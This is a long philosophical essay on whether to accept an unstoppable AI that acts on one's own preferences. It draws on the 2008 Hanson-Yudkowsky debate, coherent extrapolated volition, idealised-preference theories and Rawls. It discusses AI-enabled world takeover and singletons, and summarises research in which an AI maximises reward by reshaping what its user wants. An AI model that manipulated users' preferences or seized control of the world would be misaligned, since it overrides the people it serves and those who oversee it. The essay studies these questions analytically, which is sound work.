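# Should you accept an AI that would remake the world according to your own preferences?

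## What is the offer, and where does the question come from?

Suppose someone offers you control of an artificial intelligence (AI) powerful enough to remake the world. Nobody can resist it, and it acts only on your preferences, not on those of its builders or anyone else. You are free to turn it down. Should you accept?

That is the offer, and whoever receives it is the recipient. The question belongs to ethics and political philosophy, which study what people want, what makes a life or a society go well, and what could give one person the right to rule everyone else. Whether engineers could build such a machine is a separate question, and for most of the argument you can assume that it exists and works.

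The phrase "acts on your preferences" is itself ambiguous. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A follows his decision but doesn't get him what he wants. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this fuller sense his volition, and advises anyone who finds a genie that follows only decisions to lock the bottle away. The AI in the offer would get you the diamond, but how much further it may go is contested. It might act on your idealised preferences, meaning what you would want if you were better informed, thought more clearly and had time to reflect. That improved version of you may want things you would not recognise.

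### The debate of 2008

The question grew out of a long argument about how advanced AI would arrive. It took place in November and December 2008 between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who both wrote for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was the nickname for what Yudkowsky expected, which was that an AI would become good enough at AI design to improve itself, the improved version would be a better designer still, and the process would run so fast that one machine would get far ahead of everyone else.

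Hanson thought this very unlikely. He had opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its own tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries at once. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson thought that innovations leak, that firms need one another's inputs, and that a lead seldom grows into control of everything. Yudkowsky's scenario seemed to him to need growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that his argument did not depend on the week and would work as well if the rise took two years.

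Hanson saw that none of this settles what you should do with such a machine if you have one. Summarising Yudkowsky's position, he accepted its last step: if you cannot stop others from trying to build a superhuman AI, and such an AI would achieve whatever ends it had, the only reasonable course is to try to be first with an AI whose ends you know and have chosen well.

Hanson disliked the talk of taking over. On 29 November he warned against "total tech wars". He argued that any new technology makes winners and losers, so people can always see it as a battle, and that once a large enough group believes it is in a total war, it is in one. In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, he added that if a project announced an AI meant to take over the world, he would hear that as a declaration of total war. Yudkowsky answered that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket, and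 that somebody waging total war ought at some point to stab someone in the throat. By 9 December Hanson was describing the scenario more starkly, as a small team of geniuses building "a God to rule us all", which forever loves whatever its makers told it to love.

Yudkowsky set out his defence two days later, in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). He wrote that good builders give the AI a procedure instead of their own values. The procedure, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), works out what humanity's idealised preferences would agree on. He cared about this for personal reasons, since his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. Hanson commented that "even very meta loves are loves". Wanting the AI to follow a procedure is still wanting something, and people who do not share that want may treat the attempt to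 install it as an act of war. Yudkowsky thought this unfair, because someone who shares out a pie does show a taste for fairness but is not on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie.

Hanson also distrusted the story because it was so dramatic. *Distrusting Drama* (2008) lists reasons to doubt dramatic claims, including the speaker's incentives and the speaker's fondness for loose new abstractions. Hanson guessed that this fondness had misled Yudkowsky. This is a fair point about how likely the scenario is, but a weak objection to asking what you would do in it.

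### "Not Taking Over the World"

In his 15 December post "Not Taking Over the World", Yudkowsky argued that if an AI can improve itself very fast, and its builders have learned how to specify its goals, then taking over the world is the default and avoiding it takes ingenuity. So he asked Hanson what he would do if someone gave him unlimited power and he wanted to avoid taking over.

Unlimited power here means being able to bring about any world you can describe, exactly as described and without side effects. Yudkowsky builds up the idea through a series of stipulations, each of which removes an excuse rulers ordinarily have.

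With this much power, you could not plead self-defence. Your enemies could not hurt you, so you would have no need to crush them and no excuse for treating them with less than the greatest consideration. You would also lose a reason for surveillance. Real governments watch people partly because rebellion is possible. Where it is impossible, a ruler who still restrains his subjects for fear of it is, in Yudkowsky's words, "simply a tyrant who enjoys power". Nor could you say that you wanted to help but were unable. If you left someone ill, you would have to argue that you ought not to cure them, which is much harder to show. The null action (holding the power and doing nothing with it) is therefore a choice that needs a defence like any other.

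The AI's perfect precision rules out a subtler excuse. People often defend a bad result in one case by saying that laws are blunt and the general rule is good. Yudkowsky's example is another Fred, Fred the Deranged, who spends all day giving himself electric shocks. Ordinarily you might say that a law protecting everyone's rights has to protect Fred's as well. With unlimited precision, you could protect everyone's rights except his. If you would still leave him to his shocks, you must think that Fred himself has some claim to be left alone, and you need to explain what that claim is.

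Yudkowsky stipulates that the AI is not sentient. It feels neither pleasure nor pain and has no interest in itself, so it is only a means. This rules out two more ways of avoiding the question. Someone might argue that any intelligent being pursues its own interests, so building one only adds a trading partner to the economy. (Yudkowsky calls it a "Ricardian" partner, after the economist David Ricardo, who showed that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything.) Or they might argue that the AI is humanity's successor and the future is now its business. You could use the AI to create a new person, but nothing forces you to, and you would have to show that doing so was right.

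Finally he drops the known laws of physics and requires only that all quantities be finite. He is challenging anyone whose answer to questions about the future is "more", as his once was. He used to think that a mind should make itself as intelligent as the available hardware allowed, as quickly as it could. But with unlimited hardware a mind can keep enlarging itself forever, so this didn't answer the question of what life is for. That was when he first asked what rate of growth would be good for the mind that was growing. Population raises the same difficulty. If you would create a quadrillion people, why not a quintillion? No number is an obvious place to stop, so you have to say what makes a single life worth living.

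With all of this in place, circumstances can no longer explain what the holder of the power does. His values have to explain it.

### Taking the power and using it

Hanson replied indirectly, with a scene based on Tolkien in which the one ring of power lies on a pedestal, a dozen people stand around it, and whoever grabs it first becomes invincible. He said he would grab it if he expected to do better with it than whoever was about to take it. Then he would think very carefully and look for advice.

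Yudkowsky pointed out that Hanson had answered a different question. In Yudkowsky's version, somebody had already given Hanson the ring, so he wasn't asking whether Hanson would take it. He then asked what Hanson would say if the economist Tyler Cowen had the ring and Hanson were one of his advisers. Hanson recommended no sudden moves, and complained that it took a lot of effort to work out an answer now to a problem that would probably never come up.

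The distinction between taking the power and using it is a good one, though it does not only help Yudkowsky's case. Whether to take the power depends on who else might get it, what they would do with it, and whether anyone has a right to take it. You can ask how best to use it without settling any of that, but a good answer does not by itself justify taking it. Hanson had allowed that, even if he would make the best ruler of those around the pedestal, the others might see his grab for the ring as an act of war and might kill him before he reached it. Yudkowsky leaves out their objection by starting after the handover. An offer brings it back, because the recipient does not have the power yet and may refuse it. But he can hardly decide without some idea of what he would do with it.

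### A more modest machine

It is unclear whether unlimited power includes unlimited knowledge. If it does, the holder already knows everything that bears on the choice, and it is hard to see what ordinary people could learn by imagining themselves in his place. If it does not, he can produce exactly the world he describes while having little idea what living there would be like. "Without side effects" then seems to promise little, since side effects are mostly things that people failed to foresee. Acquiring the knowledge could also cause harm, because to find out in full detail what a world would be like, the AI might have to simulate it, including everyone who suffers in it.

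The thought experiment still works if "precision" means only that the AI will make the world match whatever description you give. You would still not know what to describe, and the thought experiment should keep that ignorance because it is most of what makes the question hard.

A bigger limitation is that no real machine would have unlimited power. In the finite version of the offer, the recipient gets a loyal AI that can outplan and outbuild any rival, but it works with real materials, needs time and sometimes makes mistakes. A similar case came up in the 2008 debate, when Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, considered computer emulations of human brains that would work obediently while their owners stayed rich. He remarked that anyone who could control such workers so well could also use them to create a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single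 decision-maker at the highest level.

In the finite version, the excuses become real considerations again. A rival project may be a few months behind, so the recipient must decide whether to stop others from following his path, which would require watching them. Rules have to be general again, because the AI cannot make a separate law for each person. Other people can also fight back. When Yudkowsky allowed that the AI's rise might take two years, Hanson observed that if it were visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it.

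Yudkowsky had argued for this kind of restraint when he was thinking about a world with physical limits. In "Singletons Rule OK", written two weeks before the post on unlimited power, he said that a satisfactory future needs a stable way to prevent certain uses of computing power. Otherwise a sadist in an obscure star system could torture septillions of captive minds. He was concerned for the victims, not the ruler's safety, but the two are hard to separate in a finite world, because a ruler who has been overthrown can't protect anyone. The recipient may therefore be right to claim that restraint is necessary, though the same claim would sound like a tyrant's excuse if his power were unlimited. But he is badly placed to tell whether the claim is true.

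So a verdict about the unlimited case does not automatically apply to an actual AI. Yudkowsky said that thinking about the infinite case had changed how he thought about the finite one, and it seems a good way to find out what you would value if nothing stood in your way. But whether to accept an actual AI depends much more on the things he assumed away.

### Three questions in one

"Should you accept?" runs together several things that need separate answers.

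One question is whether accepting is rational for the recipient, in the sense that it serves what he wants. It may not, even though the AI acts on his wants, because wants can rest on mistakes, as Fred's did about the box. Some people would also prefer that nobody held such power, themselves included, and if they accepted it, they would do so largely to get rid of it. The good superintelligence that Yudkowsky pictured in *What I Think, If Not Why* similarly sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when people no longer need it.

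Whether accepting is morally permissible is a separate question, which depends on what the recipient owes to the billions of people nobody consulted. He could get everything he wanted and still wrong them all. Even if he improved all their lives, he might wrong them if they had a claim to run their own affairs. Political philosophers call the right to rule legitimacy and distinguish it from ruling well, which a benevolent usurper might do without having that right.

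Another question is whether the resulting world would be good, and by whose standard. Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed this a few days before the post on unlimited power. Hanson expected values to keep changing as emulated minds took over from biological ones. When Yudkowsky asked for an example, Hanson suggested emulations who are only mildly upset at dying while other recent copies of them live on, and said that this did not seem terrible to him. Yudkowsky worried that a future in which almost nobody shares your values will contain very little that you value. Those emulations might think their world is good, but many people alive now would be appalled by it.

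Their disagreement doesn't cover every possible standard. You could judge a world by the recipient's present preferences, by his idealised ones, by what the people living in it think of it, or by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. A eutopia is a world that really is good to live in, whether or not it resembles a familiar picture of utopia. It would have to be good by the right standard, and people disagree about which standard that is. The recipient's own preferences are the natural place to start, because a faithful AI hardly seems able to fail by that standard.

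## If the AI does what you want, how could you object to the result?

The best argument for accepting is that you would have no grounds to object to the result. Suppose you give each world x that the AI could create a number, U(x), which is higher the more you prefer that world. The AI then creates the world with the highest number, x*. To object to x*, you would have to name another world it could have created that you would prefer. But if you preferred that world, it would have had a higher number, and the AI would have created it instead.

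Almost any complaint can be answered in the same way. If you find the new world too comfortable because nobody in it has to struggle for anything, then worlds with more struggle were higher on your list, and the AI should have picked one of them. If the change happened too fast for you, slower versions were on the list too. Any flaw in this argument is probably in the ranking.

### A ranking on which you should refuse

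The AI can only choose among worlds in which you accepted, so x* is the best world you can get by accepting. We haven't yet compared it with r, the world that follows if you refuse.

A defender can try to close the gap by arguing that the AI could make a perfect copy of r, with the same people, governments and luck, and then switch itself off. That copy is on the list, so x* is at least as good as the copy, which is as good as r. On this argument, you lose nothing by accepting.

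This argument works if you care only about what a world contains, but not if you also care how it came about, because r and its copy have different histories. In the copy, one person looked over all the possible futures and chose this one for everyone else.

Suppose a woman scores worlds out of 100 for what they contain, then subtracts 60 points if one person chose the world for everybody. The best world the AI can make for her has everything she wants but scores only 40. The ordinary future has wars and illnesses, but she gives it 55 because nobody is in charge of it. She should turn the offer down, and her reasoning is sound. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post about unlimited power, writing as xxd, had a similar ranking. xxd wanted nobody, xxd included, to hold absolute power, and saw only one use for it, which was to stop someone evil from getting it. If the woman's refusal would hand the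 machine to a tyrant, the resulting future may score well below 40, and then she should accept.

It is fair to count her dislike of ruling as part of U, because if U leaves out something she cares about, it is no longer true that nothing beats x* by her own standards. But once U includes everything she cares about, the argument shows only that she should choose whichever of accepting and refusing she already ranked higher, which isn't much help.

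### Does anyone have a ranking like that?

Even if you don't mind ruling, you still need a ranking of all possible worlds, and hardly anyone has seriously compared even two. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, an essay on decision theory, describes the task as writing a formula for a genie. The formula has to rank every option the genie might face from best to worst, with ties allowed. If it ranks A above B when those are the only options, adding C can't reverse that order. The essay concedes that an unmodified human couldn't write down an exact formula of this kind, though somebody might manage it for a machine whose only goal is paperclips.

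One reason is that people often have no preference between two things even when they don't think the two are equally good. Say one world holds a few million people who live for thousands of years and do mathematics, and another holds billions who live for about eighty years and explore the stars. You may not prefer either. If you thought them equally good, any small improvement to one would make you prefer it. But if the mathematicians had slightly better food, you probably still wouldn't prefer their world. In that case, you have no ranking between the two worlds, rather than ranking them as equal.

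No function U can represent this, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists incommensurable goods, goods that people can't measure on one scale, among the main challenges to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. In that theory, you multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability, add these up, and choose the act with the highest total. The AI could still pick a world that you don't rank below any other, but there might be a great many such worlds, very different from one another, and your preferences wouldn't determine which one it picked.

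The best world, x*, may also not exist. If you would always add one more happy person, as in Yudkowsky's puzzle about population, every world on the list has a better one above it.

The AI also has to read your ranking correctly. Suppose it works from an estimate, V, and picks the world w that scores highest on V. If V is never wrong by more than some small amount e, then w is at most 2e worse for you than x*, because at worst V underrates x* by e and overrates w by e. But if the AI builds V from your past reactions, V is likely to be accurate only for worlds like the ones you have reacted to. Among billions of very strange worlds, some will score far too high by accident, and a search for the highest score is quite likely to end at one of them.

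You can set that last problem aside, since the AI in this offer is supposed to be faithful. But then you need to know which of your preferences it is faithful to.

### Wants, choices and benefits

The simplest version of such an AI acts on whatever you want now. But you might ask for the wrong thing, as Yudkowsky's Fred did when he asked for the wrong box, or getting what you want might not do you any good.

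In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease. You feel for him and strongly want him to recover, but then you forget about him. Much later, doctors cure him, and you never hear of it. Your desire has come true, but Parfit finds it implausible that this has made your life go better.

An AI that maximises U will count the stranger's cure, as it should, because you preferred it. But most of what happens in a remade world would, like the cure, happen far away to people you will never meet. So a very high U is weak evidence that x* would be good for you. You could restrict U to preferences about your own life, as some philosophers do when they want a theory of well-being. But then the AI would ignore your preferences about other people's lives, which are the ones that would make you a reasonably decent person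 to hold this power.

The AI might instead infer your preferences from your choices, as economists often do. But choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. A man who never flies may dislike travel, or he may long to travel but believe that planes usually crash. *Constructing volition*, a message to the SL4 mailing list in reply to the cryptographer Wei Dai, grants that infinitely many pairs of utility and probability functions could lie behind the same choices. It adds that some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling all the utilities doesn't change the order of the options. That's true, but the ambiguity about the man who never flies matters, because the AI should find him a very safe plane if he longs to travel and leave him at home if he dislikes it.

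Dai himself raised a deeper difficulty in a December 2008 comment on "Not Taking Over the World". He pointed out that a being who maximised expected utility would know exactly what to do with unlimited power, whereas people have to think hard about it. His explanation was that people carry out habits that evolution gave them, and evolution never gave them one for unlimited power. You could try to work out a utility function from their habits, but these cover only a limited range of circumstances, so infinitely many functions would fit each person's habits. It is like drawing a curve through a few points on a graph. The curve can go anywhere beyond those points, and x* is likely to be a long way from any of them.

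### When wants adjust

What people want also depends on what they think they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call wants that adjust in this way adaptive preferences. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes badly malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme came to talk with them about their situation, they seem to have felt no anger about it, because they knew no other way to live. If one of them had received the AI's offer before then, she might have asked for very little, and a faithful AI would have given her only what she asked for.

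Not every want that has adapted to circumstances should be dismissed. Someone who can no longer walk and comes to love chess has adapted too, and their love of chess is genuine. The problem in Nussbaum's case seems to be that the women wanted less because they had adapted to injustice. But to call their situation unjust, you need some idea of what they were entitled to, and you can't get that from what they wanted.

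An AI that stays with you for years makes this worse, because it can change what you want. In another of Parfit's cases, he offers to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and he promises you a lifetime's supply. The drug gives no pleasure, and hardly anyone thinks it would make your life better, even though you would have a very strong desire satisfied every day.

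*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models the problem mathematically. In the usual model, an AI moves from one state of the world to another and collects reward according to a fixed rule that represents what the user wants. The paper lets the rule change over time, partly because of what the AI does. If the AI's builders still assume that the rule is fixed, they may reward the AI for influencing users in ways the users don't really want.

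Suppose you want to learn to paint, and by helping you the AI can give you 5 units of satisfaction a year. Or it could spend the first year turning you into someone who wants only to watch coloured lights, which would give you 2 units that year and 9 in every year after it. An AI that looks one year ahead will help you paint, because 5 is more than 2. But over two years, changing you gives 11 units and helping you paint gives 10. Over ten years, the totals are 83 and 50. The paper finds that changing how far ahead the AI looks can partly reduce unwanted influence, but an AI that looks only a year ahead won't be much good at remaking a world.

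You could tell the AI to score everything by the preferences you have today. The coloured lights would then count for nothing, which is good. But if you would have come to prefer gardening in five years without anyone pushing you, the AI would have a reason to prevent that change. The paper compares eight definitions of what an aligned AI should do when preferences can change. It finds that each leans either towards influence people wouldn't want or towards too much caution, so there may be no straightforward solution.

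A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, Uni, argued that a person's later preferences should count for more than his present ones, because there are more of them. In Uni's example, you see that a man is about to cut his own leg while sawing wood, and you stop him, although all he wants at that moment is to cut the wood. The example is persuasive because the man already wants not to be in pain later, or would if he looked down. Without that link between present and later preferences, Uni's rule favours the coloured lights, because the AI can produce as many later preferences as it likes and then satisfy them all.

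### What you would want if you knew more

The obvious solution is for the AI to act on your idealised preferences. Philosophers developed this idea in detail before anyone applied it to AI, mostly as an account of what is good for a person.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test for whether a desire is rational, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. You repeatedly and vividly bring all the relevant facts to mind, and if the desire survives, it is rational. A fear of all dogs that comes from a single bite would probably fade as you kept thinking about how most dogs behave.

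In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton added an adviser. In his example, Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A fully informed version of him, Lonnie-Plus, would want him to want clear fluids. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie rather than for himself, since Lonnie-Plus isn't ill and may not be thirsty. The distinction matters for the offer because a vastly better informed version of you might enjoy a world that would bore or terrify you.

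David Lewis put more weight on imagination. In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), he held that something is a value if people would be disposed to value it when they imagined it as fully as possible. He took valuing something to mean desiring to desire it, so an addict who hates his craving doesn't value the drug.

All three accounts need someone who can take in a huge amount of information. David Sobel argued in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) that no such person may be possible. To know what a life is like you may have to live it, and some lives depend on not knowing about the others. Part of growing up Amish, for example, is not knowing other ways of life first-hand. Someone who already remembers a hundred other lives can't have that experience. You could wipe his memory before each life and restore all the memories at the end, but it is unclear why his reaction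 to getting them all at once should be the one that counts.

Connie Rosati argues in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) that even if somebody could absorb all that information, it would change him so much that you might have no reason to care what he thinks. Joe Carlsmith illustrates this worry in "On the limits of idealized values" (2021) by imagining "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. He thinks it probably isn't conscious, and he can't explain why it is so good beyond comparing it to abstract jazz. The ordinary Joe could have a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has just become alien.

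In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked why anyone should idealise at all. He pointed out that we usually trust one observer over another because that observer is more likely to be right. If you want to know the time, for example, you trust someone who can see the clock clearly. But on these theories nothing is valuable until the idealised person favours it, so there is nothing for that person to get right. Enoch suspected that people choose the idealisation because it produces answers they already like.

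Sobel later defended idealising against this kind of attack. Information helps you react to the thing itself rather than a false picture of it, and that seems reason enough to idealise even if there is no further fact about value. Dale Dorsey, in a talk at the University of Michigan, argued that both sides had overlooked the different purposes idealisation can serve in a subjectivist theory, which bases what is good for you on your own attitudes. He thought subjectivists do need to idealise those attitudes, but not in the way most of them suppose.

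In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness, so Sobel's defence works well here. In another, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and also wishes she didn't want that. She isn't wrong about any fact. Most people who idealise preferences would keep the wish and drop the cruelty, but she has both desires, and learning more wouldn't settle which she should give up. I think the case for idealised preferences is strong for people like Alfred but much weaker for people like Harriet, and anyone who had to plan a whole world would surely have many conflicts like hers.

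### The same lessons in a different order

Suppose the recipient is called Ruth. She believes that people should be free to live as they choose, and that nobody should suffer when someone could prevent it. She holds both beliefs about equally firmly. Before the AI acts, she plans to learn everything that bears on them.

In one lesson, she spends several months with children who are dying of a curable illness because their parents have refused treatment. In another, she spends several months with adults who never got over being taken from their parents in childhood by officials, supposedly for their own good.

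If Ruth goes to the hospital first, she becomes certain that no parental choice can outweigh the death of a child. When she later meets the adults, she is appalled, mainly because the officials were so wrong about what these children needed. An AI wouldn't have made that mistake. She decides that power over families is dangerous only if whoever holds it is ignorant, so in her world the AI steps in whenever someone is about to come to serious harm.

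If she meets the adults first, she becomes certain that no outside power should come between people and their families. Later, at the hospital, she grieves for the children and looks for ways to help without force, such as persuading the parents more effectively or finding a treatment they could accept. In her world, the AI offers help but never compels anyone.

In the end, both Ruths have seen the same things, and neither has a false belief or contradicts herself. Each thinks the other let her first shock bias how she judged everything after it.

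You could have her repeat the lessons in the other order, but the first round would already have changed her. It would be more sensible to tell her not to make up her mind until she has seen everything. But she would still have to weigh the two beliefs at the end, and the lessons would have strengthened both of them from an equal start.

Ruth could choose the order herself, but she may be wrong about which is best. If you ask which she would choose after reflecting, the answer depends on how she reflects. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting method to vote on it using the best method. He also notes that a process can too easily make people approve of it. Someone who has been brainwashed thoroughly enough, for example, will be glad it happened.

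With enough time, every reasonable order might lead to the same place, but nobody knows whether it would. Even if they don't all lead there, Carlsmith thinks a good deal of agreement might remain, since hardly any of your possible selves would want to spend the world's resources on eating bricks. Both Ruths would cure the sick people who ask for it, and the AI could safely start there. But this is much less than a world better than all others, which was the reason given for accepting.

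Some people think you should act as if all the orders converge, because if they do, you gain by reflecting, and if they don't, no outcome is better than another. Lukas Gloor, replying to Carlsmith, argued that this makes sense only for people whose values are still vague. If you already have firm convictions, you could lose them to a process that might just as easily have gone the other way. His argument seems right to me, though it also gives a fanatic a reason never to reconsider.

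### Who should do the thinking?

Hanson advises the recipient of such an AI to think very carefully first. The recipient could do the thinking himself, or ask the AI to work out what he would have concluded and act on that.

After Dai's comment about evolved habits, Anna Salamon asked him whether it was any safer for people to work out for themselves how to extend their preferences than to program an AI to find out what they would decide after long thought. She half remembered studies in which people preferred lottery tickets whose numbers they had picked, and felt safer driving than riding with an equally good driver. She wondered whether the same bias explained Dai's preference for having people do the thinking themselves.

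Dai answered that he wasn't sure anyone should be extending those preferences. He would first think about what we should want. If you do that, you may decide that some of your habits shouldn't count at all, whereas extending them assumes that they already contain the answer.

Salamon's comparison is a good one, but it assumes there are facts about what you should want, and there may not be. A driver who feels safer at the wheel is mistaken because there are facts about how often each driver crashes. If there are also facts about what you should want, and the AI gets them right more often than you do, insisting on thinking for yourself would be the same mistake. But if your own reflection settles what is valuable for you, as Brandt and Lewis thought in different ways, there are no independent facts against which to compare your accuracy with the AI's. The AI can predict, perhaps perfectly,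 where each way of reflecting would lead you, but Carlsmith concludes that at some point you have to choose, because no version of yourself has the authority to settle the matter for you.

The AI could still be a great help. It could show Ruth both women she might become, let her question them, and correct any factual mistakes. But if she asks it to decide which of them to obey, it will need a basis outside her preferences, so it will no longer be acting on her preferences alone.

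## Can you judge the result without saying what the world would look like?

Suppose your sister writes that she has married the man she likes best. You may be pleased for her, but you can't yet say whether you like him. Similarly, you can't judge "a world made according to my values" from that phrase alone, because it doesn't specify who lives in that world or how they spend their time. When Ruth went to the hospital first, her values led to a world where the AI overrules parents, but when she met the adults first, they led to one where it never does, so the phrase could describe either world.

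People react strongly to the offer even when nobody has said what the world would look like. Most people would probably switch on a machine that cures anyone who asks and does nothing else. Many would be horrified if asked to use an unstoppable AI to impose their values on the world, even if curing the sick is the only thing they would have it do. The resulting world is the same in both cases, so people whose answer changes are probably reacting to the talk of power. People who like the offer may not be judging the resulting world either. They may be thinking of four or five reforms they have always wanted, with no picture of the rest.

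Still, the horror isn't always a mistake, because the phrase does tell you that one person chose the world for everyone. You can judge how a world came about without a description of it, as the woman did when she took 60 points off any world chosen this way. It is much harder to see how, without a description, you could judge whether the world is good. To work out that the best such world scored 40, she had to know that its contents were worth 100.

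Yudkowsky faced this problem when he stopped answering questions about the future with "more." He compares the change to imagining unlimited ice cream, which forced him to ask what to do with any of it. While something is scarce, you can call every increase an improvement without saying what it is for.

The word "happiness" can leave the same gap. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, a 2013 summary from Yudkowsky's research institute, warns that an AI told to make people happy would turn their pleasure centres up to maximum. It also describes an imaginary alien species that shares nearly all human values but hardly ever gets bored, and so might spend most of its computing power replaying one perfect experience with slightly different colours. On this view, getting 90 per cent of a goal right needn't give you 90 per cent of the value, just as dialling nine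 of the ten digits in a friend's phone number won't reach someone 90 per cent similar to your friend.

The phone number is only an analogy, and some losses are clearly small (a world without opera could still be very good). But if even a few features matter as much as boredom does, a short description can fit both a wonderful world and a nearly worthless one. Knowing that everyone in a world is in constant agony is enough to judge it bad, but no single fact could show that a world is good.

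### A fair way of getting there

You might defend the new world by how people reached it rather than by what it is like. Whether you can give this procedural justification without describing the world depends on the procedure. In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) distinguishes perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice.

His example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake. If equal shares are fair, one person should cut the cake and take the last piece. He will cut it equally, because otherwise the others will leave him the smallest slice. You can say what a fair division is before anyone cuts the cake, and the procedure is sure to produce it.

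A criminal trial is an imperfect procedure. It too has a right answer, which is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime. But no set of rules guarantees that answer, so a court can follow every rule and still send an innocent man to prison.

Rawls's example of pure procedural justice is gambling. If people bet freely at fair odds and nobody cheats, the result is fair however the money ends up. Nobody could have said beforehand who ought to win, since the result is fair only because it came from those bets.

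Rawls calls dividing a cake a case of perfect procedural justice because there is a standard for the right result, equal shares, and a procedure sure to reach it. A criminal trial is imperfect because it also has a standard but can reach the wrong verdict. An AI with unlimited power could make every imperfect procedure perfect, since it could meet any standard you gave it, but you would have to give it one. Rawls observes that utilitarians always have a standard, the greatest net balance of satisfaction, and so they treat institutions as imperfect ways of reaching it. You could leave the result unspecified only with a pure procedure, where any result is fair if the procedure is fair and has been followed.

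Suppose the machine is awarded by a fair lottery in which all eight billion people have a ticket, and you win. If your neighbour asks why you have the machine and he doesn't, you can point to the lottery. But winning the lottery doesn't justify abolishing his religion, just as winning a car in a fair raffle wouldn't justify running over a pedestrian.

The lottery also differs from Rawls's bets because nobody can stay out of it. If you refuse to play cards, you keep your money, but if you tear up your ticket for the machine, you still have to live in the winner's world. It would help if everyone had freely agreed to accept whatever the winner did, but most people would want to know what the winner was allowed to do before they agreed. Even Rawls counts whatever outcome a just social system produces as just only "so long as it is within a certain range", and you can't set that range without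 saying something about outcomes.

A faithful AI might predict what everyone would agree to after a long and fair discussion, and then produce that world without holding the discussion. Rawls thinks that a pure procedure makes its outcome fair only if people actually carry it out. Otherwise a thief could defend keeping stolen money by saying he could have won it in fair bets, since almost any distribution of money could have come about that way. The AI's defender can reply that it predicts what would happen, which is far narrower than what could. That's true, but even if I knew for certain that you would have lost fifty pounds to me at cards tonight, I wouldn't be entitled to take the money from your wallet.

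Rawls derives his principles of justice from an imaginary agreement among people who don't know their own place in society. But before accepting the principles, he compares them with convictions he is already confident about, such as the injustice of racial discrimination, and is prepared to revise either.

There is another reason to doubt that a pure procedure suits the offer. Rawls has in mind people who produce things together under public rules and earn claims by doing so. He contrasts this with dividing a given stock of goods among people who didn't make them and have no prior claims on them. He says it is natural to divide such goods according to people's desires and needs. If the AI makes nearly everything, the recipient's problem looks more like dividing a given stock, and he would have to look at what each person gets.

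Procedures are more useful as grounds for complaint. Rawls thinks people are right to feel unjustly treated when a society closes some positions to them, even if they benefit from the work of whoever holds those positions. The offer creates one enormously important position and closes it to everyone but the recipient. Everyone else could object to that without knowing what the new world would look like, though the strength of their objection depends on what makes rule legitimate.

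So a procedure can affect whether accepting is permissible, but you can infer very little from it about whether the world will be good. A perfectly run lottery could give the machine to someone who makes everyone miserable. The procedure also doesn't show that accepting is rational for the winner, who may regret entering.

### Trusting a better judge

Patients let surgeons make decisions they couldn't make themselves. The recipient might do the same and trust a better judge to choose the world.

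One attraction of indirect normativity is that you don't have to say what the world would look like. You give the AI a procedure for finding out what to do, rather than a description of the goal. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, presents it as a response to the fact that we may not know what we truly want or what is in our interest. He also proposes a principle of epistemic deference, under which we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion wherever feasible because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.

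On this view, describing the world you want could do harm. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopedia article, gives the example of ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence what to aim for. They might have asked for glorious deaths in battle. Any goal you wrote down today could look as bad to people a thousand years from now. But you can't just tell the AI to do what is right, because it needs a question that it can compute an answer to. Asking what people will believe in a thousand years isn't enough either, because by then they might have accidentally drugged themselves into bliss while altering their own brains. Someone has to say what makes one judge better than another, which takes some idea of good judgement but not of the world it will lead to.

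People may find it easier to agree on a method than on a result. In an example from Arbital, one scientist thinks an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and another thinks it is a million times smaller. Neither would let the other program his number into an AI, and a number in between would satisfy neither of them. But they could agree to have the AI weigh the evidence by the rules of probability, especially if it hasn't announced an answer yet.

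The example works because an electron has a mass, and physicists have often checked their methods against results. In Rawls's terms, it is an imperfect procedure with an independent standard. It is less clear that whole worlds have such a standard, and even if they do, you need some reason to think this judge meets it. You can trust a surgeon whose methods you don't understand because you can count how many of her patients recover, but a judge of worlds has no such record yet.

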